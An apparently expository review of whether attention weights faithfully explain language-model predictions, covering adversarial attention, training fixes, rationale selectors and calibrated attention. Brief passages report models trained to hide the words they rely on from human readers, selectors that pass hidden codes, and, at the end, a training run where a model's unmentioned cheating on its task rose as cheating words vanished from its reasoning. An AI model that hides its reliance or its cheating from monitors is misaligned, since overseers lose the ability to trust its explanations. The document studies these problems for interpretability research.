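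The other objection is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. A prediction may have several sufficient reasons, as in "a dull boring film", where either adjective was enough for a negative verdict. A map that highlights only "dull" is incomplete, but it still shows a sufficient reason. Jain and Wallace accept that there may be several plausible explanations, but think a model should then highlight all of them. The attention weights in this example did not, since "dull" had nearly all the weight.

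Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. They trained models with equal attention weights, compared ordinary training runs, used attention weights to guide a simpler model, and trained adversaries that had to produce different weights for a whole dataset.

### Tasks that barely need attention

If a classifier does just as well without learned attention, its attention weights are unlikely to reveal much about its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained LSTM classifiers with all attention weights fixed at equal values and compared their F1 scores with those of models that learned the weights. Equal weights lowered the score from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB reviews and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a collection of news articles. The largest drop was on the diabetes notes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

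They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and left both news datasets out of their later tests. Leaving them out makes sense when testing whether attention can ever explain a prediction. But attention maps can look just as convincing for models that don't need attention, so these datasets are still evidence against trusting a map without further checks.

Training a new model with equal weights is also a different test from changing the weights of an existing one, because the new model can adapt its encoder to equal weights. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, tried both and also shuffled the weights of trained models. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for translation, where it shows BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

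| Task | Original score | New model trained with equal weights | Equal weights in the original model | Shuffled weights in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| News topics | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Sentence relations | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
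| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| English–German translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

On the IMDB and Yelp reviews, trained models depended on their learned weights much more than we would expect from the retrained models, but most predictions stayed correct even with the weights shuffled. On tasks with two texts, and in translation, changing the weights severely reduced performance.

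Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention explains predictions in these harder tasks but not in single-text classification. In a single-text classifier, they argue, each position's score depends only on the vector at that position, so the weight works like a gate that controls how much of the vector passes through. When there are two texts, the weights on one also depend on the other.

However, the results on sentence relations don't support this conclusion as strongly as they seem to. The model must decide how a hypothesis relates to a premise, but its final classifier receives only the weighted average of the premise vectors. In the basic design, the hypothesis can affect the answer only by changing the attention weights. With equal weights, the classifier gets no information about the hypothesis, and its accuracy of 33.9 per cent is about what guessing among three labels would achieve.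 The weights are essential here because they carry information about the hypothesis, but that doesn't mean the premise words with the largest weights matter most. Bai and colleagues' experiment with the letters "A" to "D" showed how the pattern of weights can encode an answer even when the largest weights fall on uninformative tokens.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction:

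| | IMDB, original weights | IMDB, shuffled weights | Simple questions, original weights | Simple questions, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words judged relevant | 84% | 12% | 98.5% | 22% |
| Prediction correct | 91% | 84% | 98% | 24% |

The annotators rejected most of the shuffled maps, so people don't accept just any map as sensible. But on IMDB reviews, the model usually predicted correctly even when its map made no sense. Learned attention highlighted relevant words, but emphasising them was mostly unnecessary for a correct prediction.

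In BERT, shuffling the attention weights across layers substantially reduced accuracy even for single texts. This shows that a transformer depends on its attention layers working properly. It is weaker evidence about any particular attention map, because shuffling the weights in an early layer also changes the vectors that every later layer receives.

### Variation between training runs

A difference between two attention maps means little unless we know how much maps normally vary. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained eight ordinary models on each dataset, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and other random parts of training. The models' weights were surprisingly similar for the short film reviews but varied considerably for notes that didn't show diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for such notes less remarkable.

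Other evidence suggests more variation. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained ten versions each of recurrent and convolutional classifiers, which combine each word with nearby words. On average, 40 to 60 per cent of the most important words differed between runs. In one example, two models classified a review correctly and with high confidence but attended to completely different words. The diabetes notes again had some of the least stable attention.

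This variation between runs should worry someone who uses a map to learn which words are evidence of diabetes in general, because retraining could produce a different map. But it doesn't prove that the maps are unfaithful. Two models can make the same predictions by relying on different words, and faithful maps of them should then differ. Madhyastha and Jain found that explanations based on gradients and LIME also varied between runs, which suggests that the models themselves differed.

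Averaging each model's parameters over the course of training made the models more consistent. In one comparison, it reduced the divergence between the runs' attention weights by about 60 per cent. Gradient and LIME explanations also became more consistent, as one would expect if the models had become more alike. But attention weights that are consistent across runs could still all be wrong in the same way.

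### Training a model to attend elsewhere

To meet their own objection about weights that no model produces, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models as adversaries. Each trained adversary had to match the predictions of an ordinary model while making its attention weights as different as possible. For each text, its loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

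where a is the adversary, b is the ordinary model, and λ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. Unlike the search by Jain and Wallace, this requires one set of parameters to work for every text.

On IMDB reviews, one adversary's attention weights diverged from the ordinary model's by 0.405 on average, out of a maximum of 0.693. For comparison, swapping weights of 0.92 and 0.08 between two words gives a divergence of 0.41. The adversary's predicted probabilities differed from the ordinary model's by only 0.014 on average, and its F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary model. With a larger λ, the divergence rose to 0.615 and the F1 score was still 0.905.

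These results confirm that a real model can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. But alternative weights were harder to find than Jain and Wallace's search suggested. For a review containing the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search put all the weight on one arbitrary word. The trained adversary could not move the weights as far from the original, and several words kept weights above 0.1. As in the earlier experiments, attention was hardest to change without changing the prediction for notes that showed diabetes.

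Training also doesn't seem to produce such different weights unless the objective rewards the difference. When Wiegreffe and Pinter set λ to 0, so that the new model only had to match the original's predictions, its attention weights diverged from the original's by an average of just 0.043 on IMDB reviews.

They then tested whether the adversaries' weights were as informative as the ordinary ones by using them to guide the simpler model that the ordinary weights had helped. The table shows F1 scores with λ set to 0.001.

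| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Trained adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Divergence between their weights | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| Simpler model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simpler model, ordinary LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simpler model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

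Except on the anaemia dataset, the adversary's weights were a much poorer guide than the original ones, and on both film-review datasets they did worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anaemia result to the dataset's many positive examples and the small number of telltale words in them, which kept the adversary's weights closer to the original ones.

They take the results as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful that an adversary can't easily replace. This is a reasonable conclusion about which words are useful for the task, but the results also support Jain and Wallace. The IMDB adversary classified reviews as well as the ordinary model, although its attention weights were a poor guide to useful words. It could do so because its encoder mixes information between positions, whereas the simpler model sees only the individual words. An LSTM classifier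 can therefore be accurate even when its attention weights are misleading.

Wen and colleagues also trained adversaries and found that the new weights still favoured vectors with more information about the output. This is possible because training an adversary also changes the encoder, which can then move that information to whichever positions receive the weight.

The trained adversary also does not show whether the ordinary model's attention map is faithful, because it is a different model with a different encoder and might depend on different words. The search by Jain and Wallace does test the original model, but with attention weights that the model would never produce. Neither experiment alone can therefore settle whether the map is faithful.

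People can also use attention weights to deceive others. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that models can give little attention to words they rely on, and that this misled human readers.

### What each side established

Jain and Wallace showed that many predictions don't depend on the particular attention weights the model used. A large weight on "waste" is therefore not enough to conclude that different weights would have changed the prediction. Their experiments don't show that "waste" was unimportant, because the word was still in the text and the encoder could have spread information about it to other positions.

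Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights are not arbitrary, and that an adversarial model that has to work across a whole dataset can change the weights less freely than a search on a single text can. But their tests don't show that a particular prediction depended on the words with the largest weights.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the evidence that attention correlates weakly with other measures of importance convincing. They also confirmed that very different weights can accompany the same predictions, and they accept that this matters to anyone trying to understand how a model gets from its input to its output. Both sides found that attention was hardest to replace in notes that showed diabetes.

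The remaining disagreement is partly about whether an explanation has to rule out alternatives. Lopardo and colleagues note that no theoretical result has settled the debate. Chaszczewicz adds that the evidence varies so much between tasks and tests that a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another.

### Moving attention in language models

Most of these experiments used small classifiers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* tested language models by making them attend more to function words (here including articles, prepositions and punctuation marks). The researchers had suspected that these tokens help models keep track of earlier text. They added a fixed number, up to 2, to the attention score of every such token in all heads and layers. Adding 2 raised average attention to these tokens by 16 to 24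 per cent.

The change brought little net benefit. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90, which the study considers roughly no net effect. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points. The study concludes that function words contribute through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive.

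In another experiment, the researchers added commas at likely clause boundaries. This hurt GPT-2's predictions less than adding random words did. At a distance of 80 tokens, the probability of the target word fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with random words. The researchers' explanation is that a new comma gives the model another vector in which to gather information, whereas extra attention only increases the use of existing vectors. But the commas and the random words went in different places, so position may account for part of the difference.

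A third experiment tested whether models whose attention falls faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. The models had to pick the right name from four invented ones. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0 per cent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 per cent. Between 5 and 80 tokens, average attention fell by 82 per cent in OPT and by 90 per cent in LLaMA, so the model whose attention fell less also retrieved more facts. The study seems to be mistaken in presenting this as the opposite of what attention would predict. Both models retrieved facts more accurately at longer distances, even though attention was lower there, which is better evidence for the study's view. However, changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

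The attention experiment tested only models with fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, with only two runs for each LLaMA model. The researchers confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, although many of the disappointing results were at distances of 40 to 90. The reported rise of 24 per cent is also puzzlingly small. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so attention to function words should have risen much more unless they already had about four-fifths of the weight. The reported average may include other words, in which case it doesn't show how strong the intervention was.

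Even a perfectly executed version of this experiment would not show whether attention weights measure importance. Training has already adjusted the weights to make good predictions, so moving them a little in any direction should bring little improvement on average, even if every weight accurately reflected how much its token mattered. The experiment is better evidence against the narrower idea that a token becomes more useful to a model simply by receiving more attention.

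## What it takes to get a trustworthy report from attention

Researchers have tried to make attention faithful by changing the training, by building models that can use only the words they highlight, and by calibrating attention against the measured effects of removing text. All three can produce more sensible attention maps, but their scores still need to be checked against the effects of interventions such as deleting a word.

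### Changing the training

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trace the trouble with recurrent encoders, which mix information between words, to the training task. A classifier only has to produce the right label, so nothing encourages the state at "dull" to retain information about "dull". They added objectives that do encourage this. One of them, which they call tying, penalises the distance between each word's input vector $e_t$ and the encoder's state $h_t$ at the same position:

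$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

T is the number of words, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another objective hides 15 per cent of the words and trains the encoder to guess them from the rest.

Tutek and Šnajder then shuffled the attention weights of the trained models. The table shows each model's F1 score out of 100, followed by the points it lost after shuffling. All these models compute their attention scores with a small network.

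| Task | Ordinary training | Tying | Guessing hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| News topics | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| IMDB reviews | 88.3 (−13.4) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| Anaemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

The new objectives made predictions depend much more on the learned weights, with little loss of accuracy. To find out why, Tutek and Šnajder passed each position's state through the output layer separately. In one film review, almost every position of the ordinary model gave nearly the same probability as the whole text, so it hardly mattered which positions received the weight. On the news task, the average probability from a single position was 0.887 with ordinary training and 0.615 with tying,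 where 0.5 favours neither class. Bastings and Filippova describe a related objective that makes the states at different positions less similar. With this objective, erasing highly attended positions changes the decision more easily.

Tying removes one obstacle to faithfulness, the mixing of words before the attention layer. But even if it worked perfectly, the model would average individual words, like the simpler models Jain and Wallace tested, and the attention map would still leave out the value vectors. The shuffling test shows that the prediction depends on the learned weights, but not that the most attended word matters most.

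The largest drops may also exaggerate the effect. In the anaemia model with tying and dot-product attention, equal weights reduced the F1 score from 91.0 to 0, which means the model no longer correctly assigned any text to the positive class. A small shift towards the negative class could cause this if most states lie close to the boundary between the classes, and tying tends to put them there.

Tutek and Šnajder define a faithful attention map as one that puts most of its weight on words a human reader would consider relevant. This definition is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, and their penalty directly rewards neither. They call the method "by no means foolproof", and their preliminary results with deeper encoders suggest that the problem grows with depth. With three recurrent layers, shuffling the attention weights lowered the ordinary IMDB model's score by only 1.4 points.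 It lowered the score of the model with tying by about 21 points, compared with 43 for the shallower encoder.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, gave each word in the vocabulary a learned score $s$ that is the same in every text. The model multiplies the word's contribution by this score:

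$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_i\, h_i$$

In the simplest version, $s$ is the sum of the entries in the word's input vector, multiplied by one learned number for that word. The method is meant to make the model rely more on the words themselves and less on information mixed in from their neighbours.

To test this, researchers deleted words in order of importance, ranked either by attention weight alone or by attention weight multiplied by its gradient. The results are averages over five datasets and five encoders, again with a small network computing the attention scores.

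| Ranking | Class changes after deleting the top word, without → with word scores | Share of words deleted before the class changes, without → with word scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% → 7.3% | 44% → 39% |
| Attention weight × gradient | 11.7% → 14.0% | 32% → 17% |

The word scores greatly improved the ranking that uses gradients, but the attention weights themselves became slightly worse at finding the most important word. This is because the model now also multiplies each word's state by its word score, so an attention map, which shows only the weights, omits one more factor than before. Suppose "dull" has a weight of 0.6 and a word score of 0.1, while "film" has a weight of 0.1 and a word score of 3. The model multiplies the state for "dull" by 0.06 and the state for "film" by 0.3, but the map shows 0.6 and 0.1. The gradient with respect to the weight includes the word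 score, so the improvement comes from using word scores and gradients together.

In 40 of 50 comparisons, the combined ranking also needed fewer deletions than word omission and two gradient methods. But those methods were applied to models without word scores, and adding word scores usually improved their results too, so part of the advantage comes from comparing different models. The loss in this approach still measures only prediction quality.

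Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, aimed for stability, because attention maps can change a great deal after a small change to the input. They trained replacement weights with three goals:

- The predictions should stay close to those of the original model.
- The most attended tokens should overlap with the original ones.
- Small changes to the new weights should have little effect on the prediction.

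The attention maps became far more stable. Replacing one word in a short film review with a close synonym changed BERT's attention by a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.315 with ordinary attention, but only about 0.000002 with the new weights. The F1 score fell only from 0.912 to 0.907.

Stability is a poor measure of faithfulness. An attention layer that gave every text the same weights would produce perfectly stable maps. The overlap goal preserves the original ranking even where that ranking is wrong. The goal of stable predictions also conflicts with the work of Tutek and Šnajder, who consider it a good sign when changing the weights changes the prediction. Hu and colleagues describe an ideal in which the prediction withstands any change to the weights, however large, but the weights in such a model would have no influence on the prediction.

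Erasure tests provide better evidence for the method because training did not optimise for those tests. The new weights did better than ordinary attention on both erasure measures in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the size of the gain varied widely. For the simplest recurrent model on short reviews of films, the score for how much removing the top tokens hurts the prediction rose by only about 5 per cent.

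### Predicting from selected words alone

A more drastic remedy is to let the model make its prediction from only the words it presents as its explanation. One part of the model, the selector, reads the whole text and decides which words to keep. Another part, the predictor, receives the kept words and nothing else. If S(x) stands for the words selected from text x, the output is

$$\hat y = p\bigl(S(x)\bigr)$$

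Bastings and Filippova note that models of this kind can guarantee faithful explanations, because the predictor cannot use a word it never receives. If we change an unselected word in a review, such as "plot" to "story", and the selection stays the same, the prediction must stay the same too. Softmax attention offers no such guarantee, because every token gets at least a little weight. The predictor must also process the selected words from scratch, because the encoder's states at those positions could carry information from the rejected words.

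The guarantee does not cover the selector, which processes the whole review. Suppose the selector classifies "The plot drags but the acting is superb" as positive and passes on only the word "the". For negative reviews it passes on "a", and the predictor has learned this code. The explanation "the" is correct in the sense that the predictor received nothing else, and replacing it with "a" in the predictor's input would reverse the prediction. But the evidence came from "superb". Deleting "superb" from the original review may make the selector switch to "a", which would change the prediction even though "superb" was never part of the explanation.

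So the explanation is faithful for changes made between the selector and the predictor, but not necessarily for changes to the text. Bastings and Filippova briefly mention this weakness as a sensitivity to "trojans". It can develop unintentionally, as Bai and colleagues found when their selector started to pick words such as "and". Their experiment also suggests testing the selected words on a separate model that was not trained with the selector. If this model makes the same prediction, the words contain the evidence; otherwise, the selector has probably passed its own prediction to the predictor through its choice of words.

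Even a selector that doesn't use a code gives only a partial account of which words matter. In "a dull boring film", it could keep only "dull", and a reader could not tell that the verdict would have been the same without that word.

### Fitting attention to measured effects

Cohen-Wang and colleagues started by measuring what happens when a language model can't use parts of its input, and then learned how to predict those effects from attention. Their method, AT2, takes 2,000 example prompts with the model's responses. For each one, it hides a random selection of the input tokens 32 times, with each token having an even chance of being hidden, and records how likely the model still is to produce the same response. It then learns one coefficient θ for each attention head. The score of token i is

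$$\tau_i = \sum_{h} \theta_h\, a_{h,i}$$

where $a_{h,i}$ is the average attention that token i receives from head h while the model writes the response. The sum covers every head in every layer. Training adjusts the coefficients until the total score of the tokens left visible correlates as closely as possible with the measured probabilities, after a transformation that puts them on an unlimited scale.

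Suppose a model has two heads and its prompt has three sentences:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from head A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Attention from head B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Measured effect of removal | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Score with coefficients of 2 for A and 0 for B | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Average attention ranks the third sentence first, although removing it has the smallest effect. Weighting the heads by the learned coefficients excludes head B and recovers the correct order. Head B might do something useful, but its weights don't show which sentence the response depended on.

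AT2 consistently did better than average attention and gradients in tests on summaries, question answering and models that write out their reasoning. It performed about as well as a method that removes text many times for every new response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2's scores to discard irrelevant passages before a model answered a question, which improved the answers more than using average attention did.

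In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to models that reason in writing about images. They divided each image into regions and learned to predict what happens when the model cannot attend to a region. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL. The rank correlation compares predicted with measured effects, and the next column shows how much the log-probability of the model's text falls without the five highest-scoring regions.

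| Method | Rank correlation | Drop after masking top five regions | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Attention with learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Relevance propagation passes credit from the output back through the layers to the input. Random scores should have a correlation of about zero, so something in the measurement may be raising all the figures in that column. If so, average attention was only slightly informative.

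Average attention and AT2, the learned method, use the same attention weights and differ only in their coefficients. AT2 starts training with equal coefficients, so it begins as average attention. All of its improvement comes from adjusting them using measurements of what the model's output depended on. The weights therefore contain information about importance, but a reader can't extract it without first measuring importance in some other way.

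The calibration doesn't always transfer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got similar results whether they trained on the task being tested or on a general collection of instructions. But when Kang and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on documents, the rank correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.70 after training on documents. They also trained only on examples that the model had answered correctly. When the model's reasoning led to a wrong answer, which is when a developer most needs a reliable explanation, the predicted effects became less accurate about a fifth of the way through.

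Adding up scores also fails when words can substitute for each other. In "a dull boring film", the output is 1 if at least one of the adjectives is present and 0 if neither is. The best additive approximation gives each adjective 0.5 and adds a constant of 0.25. It predicts 0.25 with neither word, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, which is off by 0.25 in every case. Rescaling the attention weights could not produce these equal scores, because the only head gave "dull" about 140 times the weight of "boring", and multiplying both weights by the same coefficient preserves that ratio. In a model with more heads, another head might correct the imbalance.

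Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that attention weights can also reflect evidence for words the model doesn't write. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, so the weights still reflect the evidence for "dog" even if the model writes "cat".

### Why not use a method built to measure importance?

Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should use attention to find which words mattered to a prediction, when many other methods are designed for that. Researchers often judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, so they could use the gradients instead. Even in translation, where people first read attention weights as importance, Bastings and Filippova cite evidence that methods designed to measure importance match words to their translations better than attention does.

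These methods can also address known weaknesses. Integrated gradients, for example, still work when an output has reached its ceiling and the ordinary gradient is zero. The method works by starting from an empty baseline b, moving towards the real input x in m small steps, and averaging the gradient along the way:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)\cdot (x_i - b_i)$$

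Suppose the output is $x_1 + x_2$, capped at 1, and both inputs are 1. The ordinary gradient is zero. But along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each input is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each input gets a score of one half.

One argument for using attention is that it takes less computation than the alternatives. Bastings and Filippova weren't persuaded by this in 2020, since a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network. The argument is stronger for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning, because each step may need its own explanation. In tests by Kang and colleagues, gradients took more than 100 times as long as attention with learned coefficients. AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when it has to recompute attention weights that the software didn't save.

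Calibrated attention takes little compute to use, which is a good reason to choose it if enough people will use it to justify the initial computation. For AT2, that is about 64,000 forward passes for each language model. Unprocessed weights take just as little compute but are much less accurate, so low compute is a weak reason to choose them.

A second reply is that the alternatives have problems too. Bastings and Filippova accept that removing words can create text unlike anything in the training data, and that a list of scores for individual words can't fully explain a complex model. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, write that many existing methods count only direct effects, even though when a model writes out its reasoning, part of the prompt may affect the answer only through an intermediate step.

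Suppose a model writes an intermediate step that depends entirely on the first sentence of the prompt, and that 60 per cent of the answer's score goes to that step and 40 per cent to the prompt's last sentence. A method that counts only direct effects gives the first sentence a score of zero. Walker and Ewetz multiply the scores along each path, so the first sentence gets 60 per cent. They report average improvements in faithfulness of up to 40 per cent. But to keep long chains of multiplication stable, they replace negative scores with zero and make the rest sum to one. Like attention maps, their scores therefore can't show that a sentence counted against the answer.

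These gaps are a reason to test any explanation method before relying on it. They don't make attention weights more faithful.

The best defense of attention weights is that they help explain how a model works, even if they don't measure how important each input is. Bastings and Filippova agree that studying what attention does inside a model is worthwhile. A researcher who wants to understand a particular head needs its attention weights, because they show exactly how the head combined its value vectors. A pattern in the weights can also suggest what the head is for, which the researcher can then test by removing the head.

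*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies that change an attention head's output and measure the effect on the model. The simplest method sets the output to zero and measures how much the model's performance drops. Because a zero output may be unusual for the model, some researchers use the head's average output instead. Such studies have found that some heads have specialised functions, but also that models can lose most of their heads without a catastrophic drop in performance.

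A small drop in performance after removing an attention head doesn't prove that the head does nothing, because another head may do the same job. Researchers therefore also have to remove heads in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of heads.

Attention can also be useful to people who are not trying to understand the model. Bastings and Filippova cite a study in which people completed a task faster with highlighting from attention trained on human annotations than with random highlighting or highlighting from ordinary attention. Speed was the right measure for that purpose, but a developer can't use it to learn what the model relied on.

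### Explanations that models write

Training a language model to give good answers also leaves its written explanations unchecked. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* asked models to name the most important word in a text and checked whether hiding that word changed their answer. For one model on a sentiment task, the answer changed 12.0 per cent of the time at first, 12.6 per cent after training on correct answers, and 30.0 per cent after training on words whose removal had the largest measured effect. Training that acts directly on the written reasoning can make it less faithful. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run of this kind, in which words associated with cheating on the task became 61 per cent less frequent, while the share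 of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.
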